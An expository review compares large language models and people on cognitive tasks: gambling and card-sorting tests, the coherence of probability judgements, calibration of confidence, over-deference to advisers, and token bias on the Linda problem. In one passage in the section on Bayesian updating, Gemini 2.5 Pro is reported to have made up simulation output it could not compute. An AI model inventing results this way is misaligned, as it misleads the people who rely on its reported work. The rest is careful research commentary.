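*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of learning. The researchers gave three psychological tests to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They also tested 360 people in Xi'an, 120 on each test.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players chose from four decks of cards for 80 rounds. Two decks paid well each time but had large penalties that made them worse in the long run. In the last ten rounds, people chose the other two decks 62 per cent of the time, and Claude chose them 97 per cent. All five models scored higher than people over the whole task.

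Li and colleagues then fitted a theory in which the value E of a deck changes after every round:

E(new) = A × E(old) + u,

where u is the value of the latest payoff, added only if the player chose that deck. They call A the learning rate, but it really measures how much a player retains from earlier rounds. It averaged 0.71 for people and between 0.86 and 0.99 for the models. After ten rounds, a payoff would keep about 3 per cent of its influence on a typical person and 55 per cent on Claude. The paper says that people weighed recent and past outcomes more evenly than models did, but this formula implies the opposite.

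The models were also more sensitive to the size of payoffs. A penalty ten times as large counted only about twice as much for people, but nearly nine times as much for Claude. The two good decks were equally profitable, yet the models strongly preferred one over the other. Claude chose the one with rarer penalties 88 per cent of the time, and o4-mini chose the other one 80 per cent of the time, while people split their choices almost equally. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to how often penalties occur, but this does not help much with prediction, since Claude and o4-mini preferred different decks.

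Players know the odds in the Cambridge Gambling Task. They see ten red and blue boxes, guess the colour of the box that hides a coin, and stake between 5 and 95 per cent of their points. People staked more when the odds were better. The models changed their stakes much less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90 per cent throughout. Li and colleagues treat this as a failure to adjust to risk. However, players were told to maximise their points, and always staking 95 per cent on the more common colour gives the highest average score. GPT-4o and Gemini consistently staked little, which is harder to explain, and Gemini scored lower than people.

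In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning after eight consecutive correct answers. Four of the models beat people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. People mostly made errors unrelated to the old rule, while the four models that beat them more often kept using a rule that had just expired. Even a perfect player will usually make one such error at every change, because the change is unannounced, so these errors don't necessarily show inflexibility. The difference could simply reflect that the models made fewer careless errors.

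Some of the statistical differences are also tiny in practice. One parameter in this task measures how strongly a player responds to being told "correct". It was 0.9974 for people and 0.9997 for GPT-4o, a gap that makes almost no difference to how either would play. The reported standardised difference is still nearly 19, because the estimates hardly varied within each group.

The strongest evidence that the models learn differently from people is therefore how slowly the models forgot. But in every round, the prompt listed all of the model's earlier choices and results, while people had no such record. The difference could come from the limits of human memory rather than from how people and models use what they remember. Researchers could test this by giving people the same written record, or by showing models only the last few rounds.

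Models do not always use the written record they are given. Horowitz and Plonsky also gave their models the full history in one condition, but the models still relied mostly on the latest round. Those models had to answer with a single letter, whereas Li and colleagues asked theirs to give reasons before choosing. The models and tasks also differed, but reasoning is a plausible explanation. When Xue and colleagues had models count letters, reasoning removed most of the advantage of recent items. If reasoning is the explanation, the same model might rely mostly on the latest result when it answers immediately and use its whole history when it can reason first.

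## Do probability judgements go wrong for the same reason in both?

People who have neither stated odds nor a record of past results can still estimate a probability, and so can a language model. Researchers can check such estimates against each other without knowing the true probabilities. Suppose somebody thinks that a random day in England has a 40 per cent chance of being rainy (A), a 30 per cent chance of being cold (B), a 10 per cent chance of being both and a 60 per cent chance of being at least one of them. These judgements fit together, because

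P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.

A sum like this is a *probabilistic identity*. It comes to zero for anyone whose judgements obey the rules of probability, however wrong they are about English weather. The identity above has two positive and two negative terms. Others have a surplus of one or two positive terms:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

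People break these rules systematically. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) tested identities that should equal zero and found that people's judgements came very close to zero for some but were reliably wrong for others. The error depends on how many more positive terms than negative terms the identity has. When the two balance, people's judgements add up to roughly zero. With one extra positive term the total is clearly above zero, and with two it is about twice as far above.

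### The same pattern in four language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, 12 about English weather and 12 about politics and society, such as rising petrol prices. The models judged each event and each combination in a separate prompt and had to reply with only a number. All four showed the human pattern. In each family, the larger model's judgements deviated less from zero, but no model was fully coherent.

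This is better evidence than answers to the Linda problem, which was probably in the models' training data. Few people write down their estimates for "icy and not frosty", so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

Zhu and Griffiths also put each question to each model five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when they averaged around 50 per cent and least when they averaged near 0 or 100, so variance plotted against the mean forms an inverted U. People's repeated judgements show the same pattern. But part of this match is guaranteed, because answers between 0 and 1 with an average of m cannot have a variance above m(1 − m). That limit is 0.25 at an average of 50 per cent and only 0.02 at 2 per cent. The curve's height and width are more informative than its shape, and both changed with model size. The larger models were more consistent and gave extreme answers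 more readily.

### Different processes with the same averages

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the human pattern as a sensible way of using a small sample. To judge the chance of rain, a person remembers or imagines N days and counts the k days on which it rained. Someone who thought of a single day, and a rainy one, would be rash to answer 100 per cent. So the person combines the count with a prior belief about what probabilities are usually like. If that prior is a Beta(β, β) distribution, which is symmetrical around 50 per cent, its effect is the same as adding β imaginary rainy days and β imaginary dry ones:

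judgement = (k + β) / (N + 2β).

With β = 1, one rainy day out of one gives an answer of 67 per cent. If the person's underlying probability of rain is p, then k averages Np, and the average judgement is

[N / (N + 2β)] × p + β / (N + 2β).

If we substitute these averages into an identity, the terms containing p cancel because the underlying probabilities are coherent. Each positive term also adds β/(N + 2β), and each negative term subtracts it. The total is therefore 0 with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, β/(N + 2β) with one extra positive term, and twice that with two. For N = 10 and β = 1, these totals are 0, 0.083 and 0.167.

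The theory can also explain the Linda problem if people think of fewer cases when they have to check two things at once. Suppose someone's underlying probabilities are 10 per cent that Linda is a bank teller and 8 per cent that she is a feminist bank teller. If β = 1 and they think of ten cases for the first question and five for the second, their average answers are 17 and 20 per cent.

Costello and Watts have a rival explanation, *probability theory plus noise*. In their account people count cases without any prior, but misread each case with probability d, taking a rainy day for a dry one or the reverse. The chance of reading a case as rainy is then

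(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

Each surplus positive term now adds d, the misreading rate, to the total. If d = β/(N + 2β), then 1 − 2d = N/(N + 2β), and the two formulas are identical. A misreading rate of one in 12 therefore gives 0, 0.083 and 0.167, the same values as the sampler.

Much cruder processes also pass the test. A system that gave a coherent answer five times out of six and answered "50 per cent" the rest of the time would leave the same totals of 0.083 and 0.167. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, one that always answered "50 per cent" would leave 0, 0.5 and 1. Any constant answer produces the ratio 0 : 1 : 2, so the ratio does not show that something is pulling the judgements towards 50 per cent. The size of the totals, the spread of the answers and their dependence on the question do rule out constant answers, in both people and models.

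The pattern shows that judgements are incoherent on average. This rules out a person or model that simply reports the share of rainy days in an unbiased sample, because its errors would average out. The many-to-one problem remains, since a prior, misreading or an occasional stock answer could each be responsible. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data cannot separate the first two.

### Measurements that would separate them

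One useful measurement is the full distribution of answers to the same question. Suppose a person believes an event is impossible, such as snow in an English July. A sampler with N = 10 and β = 1 would count no cases and always answer 8.3 per cent. Someone who misread one case in 12 would answer 0 per cent about 42 per cent of the time, and otherwise 10 per cent or more. Both processes give an average of 8.3 per cent, so only the distribution of answers distinguishes them. Five repetitions are too few to show the difference, but with an open model researchers can calculate the probability of every possible answer directly.

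Conditional probabilities offer another test. The chance of an icy day must equal the chance of ice on frosty days and on other days, each weighted by how common such days are:

P(icy | frosty)P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty)P(not frosty) − P(icy) = 0.

In the noise account, people judge P(icy | frosty) by dividing the number of days they read as both icy and frosty by the number they read as frosty. The misreadings then cancel, so the total stays at zero. The sampler pulls conditional probabilities towards 50 per cent, as it does any other probability, so the total is positive for rare related events and negative for common ones.

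| Process | Left by each surplus positive term | Answers about an impossible event | Total for ice and frost* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler, N = 10 and β = 1 | 0.083 | always 8.3% | 0.04 |
| Misreads one case in 12 (N = 10) | 0.083 | 0% about 42% of the time, otherwise 10% or more | 0 |
| Says 50% one time in six | 0.083 | 0% five times in six, otherwise 50% | 0.04 |
| Always says 50% | 0.5 | always 50% | 0 |

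*If 10 per cent of days are icy, 10 per cent are frosty and 80 per cent of frosty days are icy.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 59 people, using "icy" and "frosty" as the rare pair and "normal" and "typical" as the common one. The noise account predicts that eight of the totals will be zero, but seven of them differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler best fit the average answers of 40 participants, and the noise account best fit those of 18. In a second experiment, however, the noise account better described the spread of most people's answers, provided that its samples could include 24 or more cases. Zhu and colleagues add that a version of the noise account in which people judged conditional probabilities directly would predict the same averages as the sampler. The human mechanism is therefore not settled either, and a researcher who applies it to a language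 model has to choose between these explanations.

*How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* describes a way to estimate N from the variance between repeated judgements, which would fix one of the sampler's two unknowns. Changing N would be even more informative. Researchers could have people and models write down 5 or 20 days, remembered or imagined, before they answer. If β is 1, the sampler predicts that the amount left by each surplus term will fall from 0.143 with 5 days to 0.045 with 20. The noise account predicts no change, because d does not depend on the number of cases.

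### Newer models

Models have become much more coherent since 2024, at least when they can reason before answering. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the rule used above for ice and frost. In one question, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. In separate prompts, each model estimated the chance of closure, the chance that a particular source was careful, and the chance of closure if that source was careful, and if it was careless. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those implied by its other answers by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

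A model could have the human pattern and still show only a small difference on this test. The correct chance that the plant will close is 30.7 per cent. A sampler with N = 10 and β = 1 would answer 33.9 per cent directly, and its other answers would imply 33.0. It would look almost perfectly coherent even though each answer was pulled towards 50 per cent. Accuracy is more revealing here. When questions of this kind stated all the numbers, every model solved them almost exactly, evidently by calculating, as people might with a pencil. This rules out a general pull of that size.

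The remaining errors do not look like one shared bias. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had sizeable inconsistencies that varied from item to item and persisted when Potash reworded the question. On average, Haiku's direct answers were higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's were lower. The sampler can produce errors in both directions, but it should produce them on the same questions for every model. Haiku and Gemini answered the same questions, so a single process can't easily explain why their errors leaned in opposite directions.

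It also matters whether a model can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for related forecasts, such as the chances of each possible outcome of one event, which should add up to 100 per cent. When each question had its own chat, the judgements broke a rule of probability in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30. The count somewhat exaggerates the incoherence across separate chats, since even a total of 101 per cent is a violation. But the comparison with people is still awkward, because Zhu and colleagues' participants answered all their questions in one half-hour session and were still incoherent. The closest match for a model would be the whole shuffled list in a single chat,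 which is the setting where the newer models do best.

Neither Potash nor Filbry and colleagues repeated the weather questions with number-only answers, so the results for GPT-4 may still describe how a newer model answers when it can't reason first. They don't reliably predict how a model answers when it can reason or look back at what it has already said.

### Does predicting the next word produce the pattern?

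Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the pattern comes from the way developers train language models. They start from a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the items in a sequence does not matter, a property called *exchangeability*, then predicting the next item is mathematically equivalent to inferring a hidden quantity θ by Bayes' rule and averaging over what it might be:

p(next item | text) = ∫ p(next item | θ) p(θ | text) dθ.

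Zhu and Griffiths take θ to be the probability of the event in the question. A model trained to predict the next word would then estimate θ as the Bayesian sampler does, by combining evidence with a prior.

The argument has a gap even if we accept the theorem, because Bayesian inference does not in itself make judgements incoherent. Zhu and colleagues show that if a person had one consistent set of prior beliefs about rainy, cold and rainy-and-cold days, the identities calculated from their judgements would average zero. The incoherence comes from reusing the same all-purpose prior for each question, and nothing in next-word prediction requires a model to do this. The evidence from the four models does not show that next-word training causes the incoherence, because all four were trained that way and there was no differently trained model to compare them with. Larger models also show less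 of the pattern, even though they have the same training objective.

Exchangeability does not hold for words either, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. Zhu and Griffiths concede this but think the assumption may be a useful approximation at the level of meaning. Coin flips are a more favourable test, because their order is irrelevant if the coin stays the same. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed small open models a sequence of flips and read off the probability of heads on the next one. All the models initially favoured heads, then moved towards the observed frequency. This shift was roughly Bayesian, but only once Gupta and colleagues included forgetting in the formula they fitted, in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by γ. Exchangeability requires γ = 1. The estimates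 ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, and at 0.88, the value for Llama 3.1 8B, a flip keeps 28 per cent of its weight after ten more. Forgetting was useful in this experiment because the coin changed halfway through, but it still means that the order of the flips affected the models' predictions, contrary to the theorem's assumption.

The *martingale property* is a weaker requirement. *Martingale Score* (2025) explains that a Bayesian's current belief should not predict the direction in which that belief will change. Someone who says that rain has a 40 per cent chance, but expects to say 50 per cent after thinking about it, should say 50 per cent already. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer visible to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five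 answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. The early drift matters most for the conjecture because Zhu and Griffiths collected single answers in fresh chats, and the models in this test had not yet settled by their first answer.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had gone through pretraining only, so post-training cannot have influenced the results. They measured, for example, how far the statement "I prefer reading social observers" shifted a model from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author. They compared this shift with the one that Bayes' theorem requires, given the probabilities the model assigned to a fan of each author saying this. The two shifts were correlated in every model,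 and more strongly in larger ones, but all the models shifted too little. Even Qwen2.5 14B, the largest, shifted on average only 48 per cent as far as it should have on a logarithmic scale, so evidence that ought to multiply the odds by four would roughly double them.

People also tend to update too little on evidence, so this looks like another match, but part of the shortfall may come from the measurement. Random error in the estimate of the required shift would make the fitted slope too shallow even for a perfect Bayesian. Imran and colleagues suspect the shortfall is related to how improbable their evidence sentences were.

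Filbry and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about where accurate updating comes from. They invented classes of proteins and gave models all the relevant probabilities and the results of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, five open models from several developers strayed far from the correct answer after only a few results. The three that supported reasoning came close to the exact answer when they used it. In a harder version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method but couldn't run one, so it made up the output. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the ideal answer.

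If next-word training alone made a model infer probabilities as the conjecture supposes, the immediate answers should have been much better. The models did best when they worked through Bayes' rule explicitly, which is a different process from the quick, implicit sampling proposed for people. But more calculation does not always help. In Potash's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol was more coherent than DeepSeek V4-Pro, although it used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900.

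A looser form of the conjecture could still be right about immediate answers, since models do respond to evidence in roughly the right direction. Researchers could test this by asking one model the weather questions at several points during pretraining and again after post-training. If the conjecture is right, the pattern will already be there before post-training. The conjecture would also need to predict how large the deviations are, which would require specifying what N and β correspond to inside a network.

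## Do models hold and revise confidence as people do?

Confidence is a judgement of the probability that one's own answer is right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish calibration from *sensitivity*, the ability to tell one's right answers from the wrong ones.

Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. Ann states 75 per cent confidence in every answer, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence can't be used to identify the 25 wrong answers. Ben states 50 per cent confidence in each right answer and 40 per cent in each wrong one. He is badly underconfident, but his sensitivity is perfect because he is always more confident in his right answers than in his wrong ones.

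A common measure of sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for Ann and 1 for Ben. To measure calibration, researchers group answers with similar confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the N answers.

### What a model states and what it computes

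A model can state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. It also assigns a probability to each possible answer before the software picks one, and the two numbers often differ. On 2,487 medical questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that models stated more than 80 per cent confidence whether they were right or wrong. Llama 3.1 70B typically stated 90 per cent and GPT-3.5 100 per cent. The internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did. Steyvers and Peters describe this as a consistent finding.

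Internal probabilities can mislead too. If a model's chain of thought ends with "so the answer is C", the model will give C a probability close to 100 per cent, however weak the reasoning was. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and two Llama models reason before answering. The models' stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

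Researchers cannot read such a probability directly from a person. The nearest equivalent is to ask someone the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree, but people remember their earlier answers. Steyvers and Peters see a possible similarity between people and models. In one theory of human confidence, people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree, and researchers estimate a model's confidence from the agreement between its repeated answers. But this compares a theory of how people become confident with a technique that researchers apply from outside, so it does not show that a model uses the consistency of its answers when it writes "80 per cent".

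### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the *hard-easy effect*. Don Moore and Paul Healy argued in 2008 that it could come from a sensible use of imperfect information. A student who is unsure how well a test went should combine that impression with their usual score:

estimate = w × impression + (1 − w) × usual score.

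If the usual score is 70 and w = 0.6, a student who scored 40 will estimate 52 on average, and one who scored 90 will estimate 82.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models for the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Across all their tests, the models' average confidence was 88 per cent and their accuracy 79 per cent. In a task called LifeEval, each model was given a person's sex and an age they had already reached. It guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chances came from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the models stated 34 per cent on average when the true chance was 10 per cent. For the 20-year range, they stated 81 per cent when it was 92 per cent. Because the range sets the difficulty in advance, the effect can't be a by-product of classing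 questions as hard or easy by how often the models got them wrong.

The match is weak evidence about mechanism, because any w below 1 produces it. A model that always stated 80 per cent confidence would show the hard-easy effect in its most extreme form. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this extreme. Its overconfidence rose by 0.996 points for each point of difficulty, where completely fixed confidence would give about 1. The average rise was 0.73 for the six conversational models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1 it was only 0.05, so that model showed almost none of the human effect in this task.

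In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions at high-school, college and expert level. They concluded that difficulty affected the models' confidence less than it affects people's. The human data came from Moore and Healy's experiments, which used different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But GPT-4o's insensitivity is clear even without the human data. It answered ten questions at a time and then estimated its score. Its average confidence was 78 per cent on each of two sets of open-ended questions, although it got 74 per cent of one set right and 36 per cent of the other.

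Xu and colleagues then asked for the estimate in a separate prompt, without any answers. GPT-4o's confidence was now 75 per cent on the easier set and 25 per cent on the harder one. On the science questions, its average calibration error fell from 23 to 13 points compared with stating an answer and a confidence together. (The paper reports a larger improvement, apparently because its table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3.)

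Confidence also depended on the character a model was playing. All three models were more confident as an "expert" and less confident as a "layman", but their accuracy hardly changed. Real laymen, by contrast, have good reason to be less confident, because they know less. The models' results fit the persona theory described earlier, if the character determines the stated confidence and the network's abilities determine the accuracy. Studies of human confidence may therefore predict how confident a model sounds better than how accurate it is.

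### Looking ahead and looking back

People usually judge their performance better once they have done the task. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* with a game of guessing what 20 quick sketches show. They compared 164 people with 30 runs each of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Players predicted their score after a short practice round and estimated it again at the end.

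| | Sketches guessed correctly | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

The average person's estimate was off by 2.95 sketches before the game and 2.36 after it, while ChatGPT's error rose from 1.47 to 3.67. GPT-4o's confidence was also better when Xu and colleagues asked for it without also asking for answers. Attempting the task therefore seems to improve people's self-assessment and worsen that of these models. This is stronger evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in average confidence would be.

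Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how the task felt, for example from struggling to find a word, and that models have no such experience. But ChatGPT's confidence distinguished its right guesses from its wrong ones almost as well as people's did, with a sensitivity of 0.76 against 0.79. Steyvers and Peters caution that this measure depends partly on accuracy, but ChatGPT and the human players were almost equally accurate in this game. ChatGPT apparently had useful information about each guess but did not use it when it estimated the total.

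Training also affects people and models differently. According to Steyvers and Peters, feedback can improve people's calibration, but there is no evidence that it improves their sensitivity. Further training can improve both in a model, although the gain may be limited to the task it was trained on. Models that learned to state their confidence in single answers did not get better at saying which of two questions they were more likely to get right.

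### Erasing the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied changes in confidence through an experiment that would be impossible with people. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, two possible latitudes for a city and recorded its answer. They took its confidence from the probabilities of the answers "a" and "b", which they had rescaled to match its accuracy as closely as possible.

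A second prompt repeated the question and either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma had no access to that answer outside the prompt, so the replacement hid it, but the researchers still had the original confidence on record. The prompt also described an adviser, supposedly another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and Gemma then answered again. These variations made 36 conditions, with 2,000 questions in each.

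If c is the confidence in the first answer and q is the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that should remain after a disagreement:

c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q].

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of an answer and hears a 70 per cent accurate adviser disagree should still be 63 per cent sure. The result is above 50 per cent whenever the person's initial confidence is greater than the adviser's accuracy, so they should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than they are.

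This table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian value, in percentage points.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Without advice, Gemma became far too confident when it could see its own answer, and it never switched. This resembles *choice-supportive bias*, people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it. Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. In a task about even numbers, they replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one, and Gemma abandoned it 75 per cent of the time, so it was not just copying what it saw. The bias disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then switched 33 per cent of the time with the answer visible and 31 per cent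 with it hidden.

The same bias might explain why ChatGPT became more confident after the sketching game, since its guesses were presumably still in the conversation when it estimated its score. Researchers could test this by removing the guesses before asking for the estimate.

### Too much weight on disagreement?

When its first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched answers 85 per cent of the time. Disagreement lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires, while agreement raised it 1.10 times as much. An adviser with 50 per cent accuracy is guessing between the two options and should have no influence. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma had an even chance of switching if its initial confidence was 77 per cent. This break-even point rose to 92 per cent for advisers with 60 per cent accuracy and 96 per cent for those with 70 per cent accuracy,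 when it should have been 60 and 70 per cent.

Kumaran and colleagues think that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because a deferential model should overweight agreement as well. But a model that defers equally to all advice can still seem especially sensitive to criticism. Suppose a model always gave 90 per cent to whichever option the adviser named. If it started at 80 per cent and the adviser was 70 per cent accurate, disagreement would lower its confidence by 70 points, about four times the Bayesian amount. Agreement would raise it by 10 points, almost exactly the Bayesian amount. Gemma did not follow so crude a rule, because it switched less often when it was more confident or the adviser was less accurate, but its lopsided response does not rule out a general tendency to defer.

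Like people, Gemma gave advice too little weight on average when it could see its first answer. In experiments since the 1990s, people have typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, a tendency known as *egocentric discounting*. Those people remembered their own estimates, so the fair comparison is with Gemma when its first answer was visible. In that condition, it switched only 39 per cent of the time after a disagreement, and its confidence stayed 8.6 points too high.

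That similarity is superficial, because it results from two opposite errors. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that, apart from the boost from seeing its own answer, Gemma reacted twice as strongly to disagreement as it should have. We cannot tell whether people would overreact too if they could forget their first answer. Research on people correctly predicts that a model will defend advice that is still in the conversation, but its predictions are badly wrong when the model receives a criticism of its earlier advice without the advice itself.

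Gemma's own answer increases its confidence, but the same answer from another model does not. Gemma is also swayed by an adviser who disagrees, even when the adviser is guessing. A single mechanism would have to explain both findings. Egocentric discounting cannot explain the strong reaction to disagreement, and neither can confirmation bias, in which people give extra weight to information that supports their view. Kumaran and colleagues therefore propose two mechanisms, one that keeps Gemma consistent with its earlier answers and one that makes it overreact to contradiction.

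People may stick to a choice because it saves the effort of keeping every alternative in mind. This is a less convincing reason for a model to do so, since it processes the whole question again. Perhaps Gemma continues the conversation as a polite speaker would, standing by what it said until somebody objects. This could explain both effects, but it is too vague to predict the break-even points. Repeating the experiment before and after post-training would help test it. If training on ratings causes the deference, the overreaction should be much weaker before post-training, whereas the boost from seeing its own answer might already be present.

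GPT-4o showed both effects. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured its own visible answers, but the researchers could not measure any overreaction because its internal probabilities were not available. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Opposition does not always reduce confidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates among ten models, which privately rated their chances of winning after each round. Only one side can win, so their ratings should add up to 100 per cent, but both sides rated themselves likely to win.

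### What does "likely" mean?

People often express confidence with words such as "likely", which a model has to interpret. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people statements such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. They tested 14 expressions, from "almost certain" to "very unlikely", and gave the same task to ten models. Seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than the average individual did. GPT-4's averages differed from the human ones by 4.6 points, compared with 8.9 for a typical person. One would expect this of a system that learned from the pooled writing of many people.

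The models did worse when they could tell whether a statement was true. If Maria thinks it "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, her confidence should be the same as if she thought it "likely" of another city. People's answers differed only slightly between true and false statements. The six models that had matched people best gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average for false ones. We can describe this as a mixture,

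answer = (1 − w) × speaker's confidence + w × model's own belief.

If the model's own belief is 100 per cent for true statements and 0 for false ones, a gap of 7 points means that w, the weight on that belief, is 0.07. When Belem and colleagues used a temperature of 1, the gap for ChatGPT was 28 points, so w was 0.28.

The same tendency can distort a summary. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two studies whose conclusions the scientists considered "probable". One headline said that scientists "conclude" that human activity causes climate change, while the other said only that the study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. Neither headline accurately reports how sure the scientists were, though the caution about vaccines is welcome.

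A model that gives "likely" its usual value when asked may not act on that value. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with gambles described in words, Qwen2.5-7B chose as if "likely" meant 5 per cent. Research on how people interpret words such as "likely" is therefore a better guide to how a model translates them into numbers than to how it uses them in a summary or a decision.

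## Is the resemblance copied from human text?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so any resemblance to people might be copied. "Copied" can mean at least three things, and each leads to different predictions.

A model might answer a famous test from memory by giving its usual answer. We could then predict its answer to that test, but to little else. The memorized answer may also differ from the one most people give. Most texts about the Linda problem explain why the popular answer is wrong, so a model that has memorized them will look less biased than it is.

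A model might instead copy human behaviour described in texts. If it was trained on reports that people refuse the $100/$50 coin flip, it would refuse similar flips. We could then predict its choices for new amounts, but only where the situation resembles those reports, and the model might keep copying the behaviour when the reason for it no longer applies.

A model might instead have learned a general way of choosing, such as giving losses extra weight, from many examples of human choices and arguments. This would support the broadest predictions. The model should then show the same tendency in choices about insurance or an invented currency, and respond to changed payoffs as people do.

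### Changing the names and the story

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested for recall by changing words that don't affect a problem's logic. If such changes shift a model's answers in a predictable direction, the model has a *token bias*. They generated 500 new problems like the Linda problem and put a worked example before each one, either the original Linda problem or a version about someone called Bob.

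If the name made no difference, a model should solve about as many problems only after the Linda example (n_L) as only after the Bob example (n_B), and

z = (n_L − n_B) / √(n_L + n_B)

should usually lie between −2 and 2. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems only with Linda and 13 only with Bob, so z was 8.7. For Llama 3 70B the counts were 253 and 18. GPT-4o showed no such bias when it answered directly (14 and 18), but it did when it reasoned step by step (64 and 22). The problems themselves were new, so the models were not recalling their answers. The name "Linda" probably helped them recognise which rule to apply.

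Another of their experiments gave a more humanlike result. It used 400 new problems, each with two versions, one in which the added detail fitted the person and one in which it did not. For example, a community leader who cares about his cultural heritage might also join a cultural preservation group, or might learn to play the ukulele. Without worked examples, GPT-4o solved 360 problems only when the detail was irrelevant, and five only when it fitted. Jiang and colleagues count this as a failure of reasoning, which it is, but people are also misled by details that fit. Recall cannot explain the model's errors, because the problems were new. After three worked examples, however, GPT-4o got almost every problem right.

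*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between old and new problems. The study tested Jev, a model that chooses between given options and returns probabilities instead of text. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times, giving the wrong answer a probability of over 97 per cent.

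Those 500 repetitions tested only one new wording, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more problems. Jev got 54 per cent of its answers wrong. It always got 11 of the problems right and always got nine wrong. If it had only memorised the answer about Linda, it should have done badly on nearly all of them, and if it had fully mastered the rule, it should have done well on all of them. It seems to apply the rule only in some wordings. Imperatrice and colleagues themselves say that the contrast does not prove memorisation.

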